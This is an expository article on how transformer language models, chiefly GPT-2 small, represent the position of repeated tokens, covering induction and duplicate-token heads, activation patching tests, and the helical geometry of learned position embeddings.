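# How transformers represent the relative position of repeated tokens

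## What a head must know to point back at a repeated token

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models, receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Text often repeats itself, and a model often predicts better if it can find where the current token appeared earlier. For example, a recently mentioned name may be likely to come next, or it may be the one name that should not. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. Some of them find the earlier copy of the current token and pass on a signal about where it was, which heads in later layers use to copy from that place or to avoid it. Researchers disagree about what the signal contains. Most of the direct evidence comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each.

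### How a head moves information

The model keeps one vector at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls these vectors the residual stream, because every layer reads from them and adds its result to them. Each vector starts from the token's learned embedding. Whatever an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. The vectors have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, while a single head often works in only 64 or 128, so one vector can hold several pieces of information, such as which token this is, its position, and what came before it.

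Write x_i for the vector at position i. To decide where to attend, a head computes a query at the current position, q_i = W_Q x_i, and a key at each position it might attend to, k_j = W_K x_j. It takes the dot product of the query with every key and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

A_ij = softmax over j ≤ i of (q_i · k_j / √d), where d is the dimension of the head.

It then computes a value at each position, v_j = W_V x_j, takes the weighted sum of the values, and maps the sum back to the full width of the residual stream:

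output at i = W_O (sum over j ≤ i of A_ij v_j).

The layer adds this output to x_i. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write both formulas with the same limit, j ≤ i. This limit is the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The vector at the first copy of a word therefore cannot contain the fact that the word will appear again. The model can only handle the repetition at the second copy or later, by pointing back.

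### Two places to put position

Apart from the mask, these formulas do not depend on token order. Reordering the earlier tokens in the first layer would not change their keys or the scores they receive. Models therefore need a way to encode position, and the method limits what information a head can pass on.

In GPT-2, the starting vector at each position is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022, *Interpretability in the Wild*), so the residual stream at position 3 contains a vector that represents position 3. A head can use that vector in its queries and keys. It can also move it through its values to another position, where the residual stream then also encodes position 3.

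Many newer models apply position inside attention. Rotary encoding, the most common scheme, rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so their dot product depends on the offset between their positions. *Translution* (2025) explains that the input has no position vector and that the rotation applies to queries and keys but not to values, which come straight from the token's vector. A rotary head can therefore favour the token six places back, but the value it retrieves doesn't include that token's position unless another part of the model has computed it. Elhage and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that some algorithms are available only to models with position embeddings in the residual stream.

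### The example sentence

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like this one: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A competent reader completes it with "Mary". With the tokens numbered from 0, it looks like this:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
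| Token | When | Mary | and | John | went | to | the | store | , | John | gave | a | drink | to |
| Label | | IO | | S1 | | | | | | S2 | | | | END |

S1 and S2 are the two occurrences of the subject's name, IO is the indirect object (the right answer), and END is the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

A previous-token head attends mainly to the token before the current one, for example from "went" at position 4 to "John" at position 3. A duplicate-token head attends from a token to earlier copies of it, such as from "John" at position 9 to "John" at position 3. An induction head attends from a repeated token to the token that followed its earlier copy, such as from "John" at position 9 to "went" at position 4, and makes the model more likely to predict that token next.

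*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identifies induction heads by a behavioural test. The model is given a random sequence of tokens repeated once, so grammar and meaning can't help it. Induction heads are those that attend to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence and raise that token's score. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) also found heads that copy whole words of several tokens. Below, "induction head" means the kind that works token by token.

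### Why the attention weight is not enough

Suppose a duplicate-token head at position 9 puts 0.9 of its attention on the earlier "John" at position 3. This weight doesn't show whether the head passes on the position of that "John", because the weight depends only on queries and keys, while the content passed on depends on the values. The head's output at position 9 is mostly 0.9 × W_O W_V x_3. In GPT-2, x_3 contains the token's identity, the position vector for 3, and anything that earlier layers have added, such as the fact that "and" came just before. W_V and W_O can keep any of these and discard the rest, so one head could pass on "John" while another with the same attention pattern passes on "3". The distinction between where a head takes information from and which information it takes is central to Elhage and colleagues' account.

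Attention weights can also mislead because, as Ferrando and colleagues point out, they leave out the size of the vectors they multiply. Elhage and colleagues observe that when nothing matches, heads often attend to a default token whose value vector is so small that the high weight moves almost no information. An induction head's attention pattern also doesn't show its dependence on other heads. In the small models that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, induction heads relied entirely on a previous-token head in the layer below to find their target.

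Wang and colleagues hypothesised that duplicate-token heads copy the position of the earlier occurrence, but said they had not had time to check whether the output-value matrix copies position embeddings.

### Four candidate signals

The simplest candidate is the absolute position of the earlier copy, which is 3 in the example. In a model that adds position vectors at the input, the head can copy the vector for position 3 from S1 to S2. A later head can then form a query that matches the same vector in the keys, which lets it attend to position 3 from anywhere in the sentence.

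The signal could instead be the distance between the copies, 9 − 3 = 6. Neither copy's starting vector contains this number, so the model has to combine the positions of S1 and S2. The head also needs the position from which to count back. A head at END that counted back 6 places from its own position would reach 13 − 6 = 7, which is "store". To reach S1, it needs either the distance from END, which is 10, or the position of S2, which is 9, along with the distance of 6.

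An order or structural label would describe the earlier copy by its role, such as the second name or the name after "and". The causal mask lets position 3 hold such a label because "Mary" and "and" both precede it. But Mary's own label, at position 1, can't depend on the second name that follows, so it can record at most that no name and no "and" have occurred so far.

The last candidate contains no positional information. A previous-token head can write a content tag on "went" indicating that the token before it was "John". When "John" appears again at position 9, a head whose query matches that tag will attend to "went", finding the right token by comparing content.

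### Telling them apart by activation patching

To find out which signal a model uses, researchers intervene on it. In activation patching they replace an internal activation with the one from another input and measure how the output changes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, break the usual procedure into three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt and save its activations.
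2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, which differs in some chosen respect, and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but with one component's activation overwritten by the saved one.

The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right token minus its score for the wrong one, before conversion to probabilities. In the example, this is the score for Mary minus the score for John. Wang and colleagues report an average difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 such sentences. Zhang and Nanda rescale the effect of a patch so that 0 means the patched run does no better than the corrupted run and 1 means it fully matches the clean run.

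Experimenters can also copy activations from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are enough to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the behaviour depends on the clean ones. If two heads supply the same information and either is enough, corrupting one of them changes nothing, so an experimenter who only corrupts them one at a time will wrongly dismiss both. This can happen with repeated tokens, because duplicate-token heads and induction heads can both carry the information that a token has repeated.

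A null result for a single head is weak evidence that the head plays no role, because the result can depend on the patching method. Zhang and Nanda corrupted S2 in GPT-2 small, patched one head at a time, and counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean. With the probability of the answer as the measure, replacing S2 with the other name detected neither of the two duplicate-token heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues had described. Adding random noise to S2's embedding detected one of them, but it also made a third, less precise duplicate-token head look harmful, although earlier evidence had suggested that it helped. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise broke this third head, because its attention from S2 to S1 largely disappeared.

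A patch also reveals only the effects of what differs between the two prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the first prompt is "John and Mary … John". Using "John and Mary … Mary" as the second prompt changes both the indirect object's name and its position, whereas "Mary and John … Mary" changes its name but not its position. To isolate position, the second prompt must keep the same repeated name but put it in a different place.

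The four candidates respond differently to three small edits of the example:

- Words in front: "And then when Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- Names swapped: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- Words between the copies: "When Mary and John went to the big old store, John gave a drink to"

| Signal | Original | Words in front | Names swapped | Words between |
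|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute position of S1 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Distance from S1 to S2 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Order label | second name, after "and" | same | first name, before "and" | same |
| Content tag | "the token before me was John" | same | same | same |

We can patch the output of the heads that signal the repetition from an edited sentence into the original. If the edit adds two words at the front, an absolute signal would make later heads avoid position 5, which is "to" in the original. They would no longer avoid John at position 3, so the logit difference should fall. Under the other three signals, it should not change. A two-word prefix is a weak test if the vectors for neighbouring positions are similar, so a longer one is safer.

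The name swap has a larger effect. An absolute position of 1, a distance of 8 counted back from position 9, and the label "first name" all point to Mary in the original sentence. Later heads would then avoid Mary, the right answer, and the prediction should shift towards John. A content tag would still point to John, although the tag has moved from "went" to "and". Wang and colleagues used both the longer prefix and the name swap on GPT-2 small.

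The swap and the prefix cannot separate distance from order, because the swap changes both the distance and the order label and the prefix changes neither. Inserting words between the copies does separate them, because the patched distance is again 8 and points at Mary, while the patched label still describes John. A fourth edit, replacing both copies of John with a different name, would change the content tag but none of the positional signals. One head's output can carry both a name and a position, so a patch that disrupts only one of them should move the logit difference part of the way.

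## Two ways to build an induction head

In a sequence A B … A, an induction head has to attend from the second A back to B. In the example sentence, the second A is "John" at position 9 and B is "went" at position 4.

No head in the first layer can do this. Olsson and colleagues point out that a head computes each attention score from only two vectors, those at the current token and the token it might attend to. At the start of the model, the vector at position 4 contains nothing about the "John" before it, and the vector at position 9 contains nothing about the earlier "John" at position 3. A head in an earlier layer has to add the missing information to one of these vectors.

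An earlier head can change the induction head's key by adding information at "went", which Elhage and colleagues call key composition. It can also change the induction head's query by adding information at the second "John", which they call query composition. The choice affects what a model stores about repeated tokens, because key composition lets the induction head find "went" without any head passing on a position, while the best-known form of query composition requires a head to pass one on.

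### Key composition: a tag on the next token

Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* sets out both constructions step by step. In the example, key composition works like this:

1. A previous-token head at position 4 attends to position 3. Its target depends only on position, not on which tokens are there.
2. The head reads "John" at position 3 and adds a tag to the vector at position 4, meaning "the token before me was John".
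3. In a later layer, the induction head at position 9 computes a query from "John". This query matches the tag at position 4.
4. The induction head reads "went" from position 4 and raises its score as the next token.

In step 3, the induction head matches one part of the vector at position 4 and copies another part. It does not use the identity of "went".

To write the attention score, let t_John be the embedding of "John" and p_3 the position vector for 3. Let P = W_O W_V be the matrix through which the previous-token head passes on what it reads, and assume that this head puts all its attention on the previous token. After it has run, the vector at position 4 is

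x_4 = t_went + p_4 + P(t_John + p_3).

Let M = W_Qᵀ W_K be the matrix with which the induction head compares queries and keys. Leaving out the division by √d, its score for position 4 is x_9ᵀ M x_4. Multiplying this out gives a sum of terms, and the one that finds the target is

t_Johnᵀ M P t_John.

For any other position j, the last factor is the embedding of the token at j − 1. The head therefore works for all tokens if the product M P gives a high value when the same token is on both sides and a low value otherwise.

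Suppose the value is 6 for a match and 0 for anything else, and we ignore the other terms. Position 9 can attend to ten positions (0 to 9), and only position 4 comes right after a "John", so position 4 gets an attention weight of exp(6) / (exp(6) + 9), or about 0.98.

### Query composition: a pointer moved one token forward

Programmers call a stored memory address a pointer. Nanda's glossary uses "pointer arithmetic" for circuits that move position vectors from one token to another and later use them to decide where to attend. An induction head built this way takes the following steps:

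1. A duplicate-token head at position 9 attends to the earlier "John" at position 3.
2. It copies the position vector for 3 into the vector at position 9.
3. In a later layer, the induction head's query turns the vector for 3 into one that matches position 4.
4. The induction head attends to position 4, reads "went" and raises its score.

Let D be the output-value matrix of the duplicate-token head, and let M again be the induction head's query-key matrix, although its entries would differ from those in the first construction. The score for position j is now

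(D p_3)ᵀ M p_j = p_3ᵀ Dᵀ M p_j.

Suppose a linear map R moves every position vector one place forward, so that R p_3 = p_4. (If the position vectors lie on a circle, R is a rotation.) If Dᵀ M acts on position vectors like c Rᵀ, where c is a constant, the score is c (R p_3)ᵀ p_j = c p_4ᵀ p_j. This score is highest at j = 4 if the position vectors have similar lengths and differ enough from their neighbours.

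In the simplest case, p_n is a list of zeros with a single 1 in slot n, and R moves the 1 to the next slot. With c = 6, position 4 scores 6 and every other position scores 0, so the attention weight is again 0.98. GPT-2 can't keep its positions this separate inside a head, because each head works in 64 dimensions and the model has many more positions. Neighbouring tokens would also get some of the score.

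| | Key composition | Pointer arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier head | previous-token head, from 4 to 3 | duplicate-token head, from 9 to 3 |
| What it writes | "the token before me was John", at 4 | the position vector for 3, at 9 |
| Induction head's query at 9 | "John" | position 4, after the shift |
| Matching part of the key at 4 | the tag | the position vector for 4 |
| Score | t_Johnᵀ M P t_John | p_3ᵀ Dᵀ M p_4 |

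Both constructions have one step that compares tokens and one that moves by one position, but the order is reversed. In key composition, the previous-token head moves by one position, then the induction head compares the tokens. In pointer arithmetic, the duplicate-token head compares the tokens, then the induction head moves by one position.

The order matters even in this simplified example. A duplicate-token head has to avoid matching the current token with itself, since "John" at position 9 matches itself as well as it matches the "John" at position 3. According to Nanda's glossary, the head must combine the token comparison with a second calculation that rules out its own position. If it split its attention evenly between positions 3 and 9, it would write half of each position vector. The shift would turn these into half a pointer to 4 and half a pointer to 10, and the causal mask blocks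 position 10. The score at position 4 would drop from 6 to 3, and its attention weight from 0.98 to 0.69. Key composition avoids this because the tag at position 9 records the comma before it, not "John".

Several earlier copies of a token also weaken a pointer more than they weaken a tag. Suppose "John" had already appeared at positions 3 and 6. With key composition, the tokens at 4 and 7 would both carry the full tag and together receive about 0.99 of the attention. A duplicate-token head that attended equally to both copies would write the average of their position vectors. Positions 4 and 7 would then score 3 each and together receive about 0.83. If the position vectors overlap, the average might also resemble the vector for a position between the two copies.

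With a single earlier copy, though, the two constructions can produce the same attention pattern and the same prediction. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads with a test on repeated random tokens, and a head built either way passes it. In a comment published with their paper, Tom Lieberum used this test to find likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly from the middle layers onward. One of them is head 20 in layer 21 of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. His result shows that GPT-2 models have heads that behave this way, but not how those heads find their targets.

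### The evidence for key composition

Elhage and colleagues traced key composition through the weights of a two-layer model that had attention heads but no MLP layers, the layers of neurons that alternate with attention in an ordinary transformer. They first measured how strongly each head in the second layer reads from each head in the first. For keys, their measure is

‖M P‖ / (‖M‖ ‖P‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. They subtracted the value they would expect from random matrices of the same shape. One first-layer head stood out. It attended mainly to the previous token, and less to the current token and the one two places back. The second-layer heads that read from it through their keys were the induction heads.

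The original diagram showed no other significant composition, but it contained an error because the code had rearranged the matrices using an identity that holds for eigenvalues but not for this norm. In the corrected diagram, key composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. The actual circuit is therefore somewhat more complicated than the four steps above.

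A high value on this measure shows that one head reads from another, but not that it matches identical tokens. To test for matching, Elhage and colleagues looked at the eigenvalues of the matrix that compares the current token with the token before each candidate. A positive eigenvalue means that the matrix maps some combination of tokens to a positive multiple of itself, so a matrix with mostly positive eigenvalues tends to match tokens with themselves. They applied the same test to the matrix that copies the attended token into the prediction. All the induction heads scored extremely high on both.

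They had picked these heads partly for their strong key composition, but as they point out, strong composition gives no reason to expect positive eigenvalues, so the test isn't circular. They also warn that the test isn't proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' scores for themselves. I would give more weight to their behavioural check, in which the same heads found the right targets in random token sequences repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics can't help.

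These results show that induction heads can form through key composition, but not that models tend to form them this way when pointer arithmetic is also possible. Pointer arithmetic was impossible in this model because Elhage and colleagues added position vectors only to the inputs of the query and key matrices, never to the residual stream. The residual stream at position 3 therefore contained "John" but no position vector for a duplicate-token head to copy.

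Olsson and colleagues tested the importance of shifted keys by changing the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head replaces the key at position j with a mixture of that key and the one before it:

k_j → σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1).

Training sets α separately for each head, and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. When σ(α) is near 0, the key at "went" is almost entirely the key of "John". A query for "John" then matches the key at "went" directly, so one head can do what otherwise takes two.

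"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This gap shows how much the model gains from earlier text. In ordinary models with at least two layers, the gap rises abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of prediction error), and induction heads form over the same period. One-layer models never develop much of a gap. With smeared keys, a one-layer model did develop the gap, and a two-layer model developed it earlier than usual.

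This suggests that these models are limited by the difficulty of getting information about the previous token into the key. The test is indirect because the measure covers every way of using earlier text. These models also kept position out of the residual stream, so the experiment doesn't compare shifted keys with pointers.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, provided a more direct check. In another comment published with the paper, its researcher Adam Scherlis describes induction heads in two-layer attention-only models, often with one previous-token head in the first layer and one induction head in the second. The team replaced each head's attention scores with an idealised version and compared the resulting change in loss (the model's prediction error) with the change from removing the head altogether:

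- For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference.
- For the induction head, attention to the first token and to exact A B … A matches recovered about 65%.
- Adding longer matches, in which two tokens in a row repeat, recovered another 10%.

The 99% figure means that this head's contribution depends almost entirely on attending one token back. About a quarter of the induction head's contribution remains unexplained, so exact matching only approximates what it does. The 65% and 10% figures don't distinguish between the two constructions, because a head that used pointers could have the same idealised attention pattern. Scherlis's analysis of the weights is better evidence for key composition. He reports that the previous-token head copies token information into a new part of the residual stream, and that the induction head's query-key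 matrix maps that information back to the usual token embedding.

Query composition alone is not evidence of a pointer, because heads can also use it for longer matches. To continue A B C … A B with C, a head at the second B can use a query that contains both B and the A before it. An earlier head has to supply that A, so this is query composition, but it supplies only the token's identity, not its position. Olsson and colleagues report some query composition in their models, which could not use pointer arithmetic.

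### The claim about GPT-2

Olsson and colleagues report evidence of a second "pointer-arithmetic" mechanism for induction heads in GPT-2. An earlier head attends to previous occurrences of the current token and copies their position vectors into part of the current token's vector. The induction head then uses query composition to rotate the position one token forward, and attends to the token there. They say their own models can't use this mechanism, for the same reason that the earlier two-layer model couldn't.

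The claim takes up one paragraph, with no measurements, no specific heads named and no mention of which size of GPT-2 the authors examined. They had studied induction heads closely, so their claim deserves some weight, but other researchers can't check it against published data.

Wang and colleagues tested a related prediction in GPT-2 small by patching the paths into the induction heads' queries at S2, the second "John" in the indirect object sentences. They found no significant effect. If these heads depended on a pointer in their queries, replacing it should have misdirected their attention and weakened the signal that "John" had appeared before. Nanda's glossary likewise describes the induction heads in this circuit as reading from previous-token heads, through the token after S1. Nanda also warns that the circuit's diagram wrongly implies that duplicate-token heads feed into the induction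 heads, when both just write to the residual stream.

The null result makes it less likely that these heads rely mainly on pointers for these sentences. It doesn't rule out pointers elsewhere in GPT-2, or a smaller contribution from them in these heads. A head could use a tag and a pointer together, because their contributions to its attention score add. Suppose the tag contributes 6 to the score at "went" and the pointer contributes 3. The attention weight is then 0.999. Removing the pointer lowers it only to 0.98, which might not visibly change the model's output, even though the pointer supplied a third of the score.

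The task also makes the induction heads' contribution hard to isolate. They would normally predict "went" after the second "John". Wang and colleagues instead measured the heads' influence on the prediction of "Mary" several tokens later, to which duplicate-token heads also contribute. Other induction heads in GPT-2 small may have no role in this task, and larger GPT-2 models may differ.

A test on repeated random tokens would avoid some of these problems. An experimenter could replace the position vector that a duplicate-token head copies, for example changing position 3 to position 20, and measure where the induction head attends. Its attention should move towards position 21 if it uses a pointer, and stay on the token after the earlier copy if it relies on a tag. This measurement would not depend on how much the head's attention affects the final answer.

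One could also test for a pointer circuit using the weights, by computing p_iᵀ Dᵀ M p_j for all positions i and j for each pair of a duplicate-token head and a later induction head. In a pointer circuit, the highest value for each i should be at j = i + 1. A program could run this check on every pair of heads in a model, but it would miss circuits in which an intermediate MLP layer transforms the position vector. Any pair it found would also need an intervention to confirm that the model uses it.

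Researchers have made more progress on the first half of the proposed circuit. *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2* identifies three heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small that attend almost entirely to copies of the current token. It traces how the model uses such heads to compute neurons that respond to repeated tokens, and suggests that these neurons could help with induction later on. First-layer heads are natural candidates for copying a pointer because the vectors they read consist of only a token embedding and a position vector. No comparable analysis of GPT-2's weights appears to have been published for the second half, in which an induction head shifts the copied position by one.

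### Which construction training favours

Elhage and colleagues report that large models also form many induction heads, and that key composition with a previous-token head is their basic building block. Olsson and colleagues, whose models range up to 13 billion parameters, say that none of the models in their study add position to the residual stream. These models could not have learned pointer arithmetic, at least not by copying a position vector supplied at the input, so the use of key composition across model sizes may not show that training favors it.

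GPT-2 is a fairer case because it can use both constructions. According to Nanda's glossary, induction heads are harder to form in models with learned absolute position vectors, such as GPT-2. Nanda guesses that this is because the two constructions compete. Training strengthens a weight according to how much a small change in it would reduce the model's error. If a partly formed tag circuit and a partly formed pointer circuit both help with the same predictions, each leaves less error for the other to correct, so both may develop more slowly.

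A simpler explanation may be that key composition takes longer to form in GPT-2 even without competition from pointers. A previous-token head has to find position 3 from position 4, position 4 from position 5, and so on, and GPT-2's position vectors have no such order when training begins. The models in the Anthropic studies used sinusoidal position vectors, which have a regular relationship between neighbours from the start.

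Training a model with fixed sinusoidal vectors in the residual stream would help distinguish between these explanations. The model could use either construction, but it would not have to learn the order of its positions. If induction heads still formed late, competition would become more plausible. If they formed as early as in models that add the same vectors only to queries and keys, the delay in GPT-2 would more likely come from learning the position vectors.

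## The geometry of GPT-2's position vectors

GPT-2 learns 1,024 position vectors from scratch, one for each position in the longest text it accepts. In GPT-2 small, each vector has 768 entries. Pointer arithmetic requires a single operation that turns any of these vectors into the next one, and whether one exists depends on how training has arranged the vectors.

### A helix in three dimensions

Adam Yedidia examined the vectors with principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In GPT-2 small, three directions hold about 90% of the variance. Plotted along those directions, the vectors form a helix (the shape of a coiled spring), in order from the start of the text to the end. Yedidia tested nine GPT-2 models, four from OpenAI and five from Stanford, and found a clear helix in all but GPT-2 XL, whose curve is only loosely helical.

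*Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* shows the same shape in a small model without MLP layers. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) plots GPT-2 Large's position vectors along six directions instead of three. The pattern appears in every pair of these directions, so the curve has more structure than a three-dimensional plot can show.

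Position 0 lies far off the curve and seems to serve a separate purpose. GPT-2 adds a fixed vector, the query bias, to every query a head computes. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) reports that from layer 4 onward (counting from 0), the first position's key mostly points in the same direction as this bias, while the keys of other positions point away from it. Heads therefore tend to attend to the first token, whatever it is, which makes it a default when no other key matches the query. Researchers often put an end-of-text marker at position 0, which shifts every token of the example sentence one position later.

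The last position, 1023, is an outlier too. In the two-layer model, its vector lies near the origin, plausibly because training hardly changed it. No later token can attend to position 1023, so its vector affects only the prediction made there. A training text of exactly 1,024 tokens has no next token to score that prediction against.

The first hundred or so positions matter more for the study of repeated names. Yedidia found that in OpenAI's models these positions stray from the helix and lie further apart than later ones. The other 924 positions fit a three-dimensional helix much better than the full set does. The 14-token example sentence falls entirely within the irregular early stretch. Neighbouring positions there may be easier to tell apart, but a shift that works at position 500 may not work at position 3.

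### Vector length and layer normalisation

Before a GPT-2 head reads a vector, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The token and the position share this rescaling, so each can affect how strongly the other comes through. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, writes the input to the first attention layer, with the constants folded in, as

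(t + p_i) / |t + p_i|,

where t is the token's embedding and | | is a vector's length.

Suppose a token's vector has length 12 and is perpendicular to the position vector. If the position vector has length 5, their sum has length 13, and scaling the sum to length 1 shrinks the token's part to 12/13, or 0.92. If the position vector has length 16, the sum has length 20 and the token's part shrinks to 0.60. A head comparing two copies of "John" would then match them more weakly at some positions than at others.

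Gibson's measurements suggest that this is a small problem in GPT-2. In the small, medium and large models, the lengths of the position vectors vary only moderately after the first 100 positions. Token and position vectors are also close to perpendicular, with a maximum cosine of 0.15. Treating the position vectors as having a constant length C gives

|t + p_i| ≈ √(|t|² + C²),

which no longer depends on i. A cosine of 0.15 would make the true length at most about 7% greater than this.

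The position's part of the input is p_i / √(|t|² + C²), so a token with a longer embedding still weakens the position signal without changing its direction. A duplicate-token head in the first layer could therefore copy equally strong pointers from "John" at positions 200 and 500, but a weaker pointer from a name with a longer embedding.

Gibson suggests that the stable lengths may be useful to the model but did not test whether the model's predictions depend on them. The example sentence again falls in the early positions, where the approximation is least reliable.

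### Moving a pointer by rotation

Suppose for now that the positions lie on a circle, and that each token advances the angle by w:

p_i = (cos wi, sin wi).

Moving k tokens forward changes the angle from wi to w(i + k). The addition formulas for cosine and sine give

cos w(i + k) = cos wk · cos wi − sin wk · sin wi

sin w(i + k) = sin wk · cos wi + cos wk · sin wi.

The multipliers cos wk and sin wk don't depend on i. They form a rotation matrix R_k, and p_(i+k) = R_k p_i for every position i.

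If w = 10°, position 3 lies at 30°, so its vector is (0.866, 0.500). Rotating it by 10° gives (0.766, 0.643), the vector for position 4. Position 20 lies at 200°, so its vector is (−0.940, −0.342), and the same rotation gives (−0.866, −0.500), the vector for position 21. An induction head could therefore move any pointer one token forward with a single matrix, instead of learning a separate rule for each position.

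The dot product of two positions on the circle is

p_i · p_j = cos w(i − j),

which depends only on the distance between them. A pointer to position 3, once rotated, gives position j a score of cos w(4 − j), which is highest at j = 4. A head could also apply the opposite rotation to its own position vector and so look a fixed number of tokens back without a pointer.

A helix adds a coordinate that runs along its axis:

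p_i = (cos wi, sin wi, bi).

The first two coordinates still rotate by wk, but the third needs the constant bk added. Multiplying these coordinates by a matrix can't add the same constant at every position, but the bias terms in GPT-2's heads can.

The axial coordinate is much less useful for finding a target. To see why, suppose all the positions lay on a straight line, p_i = (1, bi), where the 1 stands for the part they share. A query (q_0, q_1) would give position j the score

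q_0 + q_1 bj.

If position vectors are evenly spaced along a straight line, a query's score rises or falls steadily with position j, so the highest score is always at one end of the text. Scores at neighbouring positions differ by the same amount everywhere, so no query can score position 4 above both 3 and 5. If the vectors lie on a circle, a query can give any position the highest score.

Rescaling the vectors on the line to a constant length would bend the line into an arc, with the positions unevenly spaced along it. If position i starts as (100, i), the step from position 3 to position 4 becomes a turn of 0.57° and the step from 1000 to 1001 a turn of 0.006°, so no single rotation can produce both steps.

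Vectors along an exact helix can't all have the same length, because their axial coordinate keeps growing. Gibson's measurements therefore suggest that the axial part of GPT-2's curve is small compared with the whole vector, or that it is part of a much slower turn that looks straight over 1,024 positions.

### Why one frequency is not enough

At 10° per token, the target scores 1 and the position next to it scores cos 10° = 0.985. The softmax turns differences between scores into ratios between attention weights, so a head would have to multiply the scores by about 152 to give the target ten times the weight of its neighbour. At 1° per token, where 1,024 positions make just under three turns, it would have to multiply them by about 15,000. Small irregularities in the vectors would easily outweigh so slight a difference in scores.

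A faster turn separates neighbours but soon repeats. At 90° per token, a neighbour scores 0, but position 7 has the same vector as position 3. Adding the scores from a slow circle and a fast one combines their strengths:

| Distance from target | Score at 10° per token | Score at 90° per token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 1 | 0.985 | 0.000 | 0.985 |
| 4 | 0.766 | 1.000 | 1.766 |
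| 36 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |

In a text of up to 36 tokens, the correct position now scores 2 and its closest competitor scores 1.766, so a multiplier of about 10 is enough. (Shrinking the combined vectors back to length 1 would raise this to about 20.) The two circles line up again after 36 tokens, so a longer text needs a third, slower circle. Moving the pointer still takes only one matrix, which rotates each pair of coordinates by its own angle.

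The designers of the original transformer built many frequencies in by hand. *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?* (2020), which compares GPT-2's learned vectors with this scheme, gives the formula for position i as

entry 2j: sin(i / 10000^(2j/d))

entry 2j + 1: cos(i / 10000^(2j/d)),

where d is the width of the model. With 768 entries, there are 384 frequencies. The fastest repeats about every 6 tokens and the slowest after more than 60,000.

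GPT-2 may also rely on fast components too small to stand out in a plot of the helix. Suppose a circle with 1° per token held 90% of the variance and a circle with 90° held the other 10%. The slow circle would contribute 0.9 × (1 − cos 1°), or 0.00014, to the difference between the target's score and its neighbour's. The fast circle, which is missing from the three-dimensional plot, would contribute 0.1, more than 99% of the difference. A direction's share of the variance is therefore a poor measure of its importance for finding an exact position.

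### Neurons that respond to ranges of positions

Researchers have also found neurons in the MLP layers that respond to position. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024) studied OPT, a family of Meta models that, like GPT-2, adds a position vector to each token. They ran the models on encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems and computer code, and looked for neurons whose activity depended more on position than on the text.

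In the second layer of the smallest model, which has 125 million parameters, ten neurons switch on and off over alternating ranges of positions. Their patterns are nearly the same apart from a shift. Together the neurons cover every position, and none is redundant. A later layer could use which of the ten are active to narrow down a token's position.

Such neurons would be easy to build if OPT's position vectors lay on a circle. An OPT neuron is active when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. If each token advances 10° around the circle, a weighted sum of the two coordinates at position i can equal cos(10°(i − m)), which peaks at position m. With a threshold of 0.5, the neuron would be active for about six positions on either side of m, and again one full turn, or 36 positions, later. This is only a possible explanation, because Voita and colleagues studied the neurons' activity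 and not the shape of OPT's position vectors.

OPT models with 6.7 billion parameters or more have no neurons that alternate in this way. Their position-sensitive neurons mostly respond to broader ranges, such as all positions before or after some point. Voita and colleagues also trained 125-million-parameter models. The alternating neurons appeared after 300,000 training batches but not after 150,000, and a model without position vectors never developed them. Small models may therefore learn a precise record of absolute position late, and large models may depend on it less.

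*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-2 models trained from five different random starting points. Only 1–5% of neurons had a close counterpart in the other models, but these included neurons whose activity varies with absolute position. These position neurons are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

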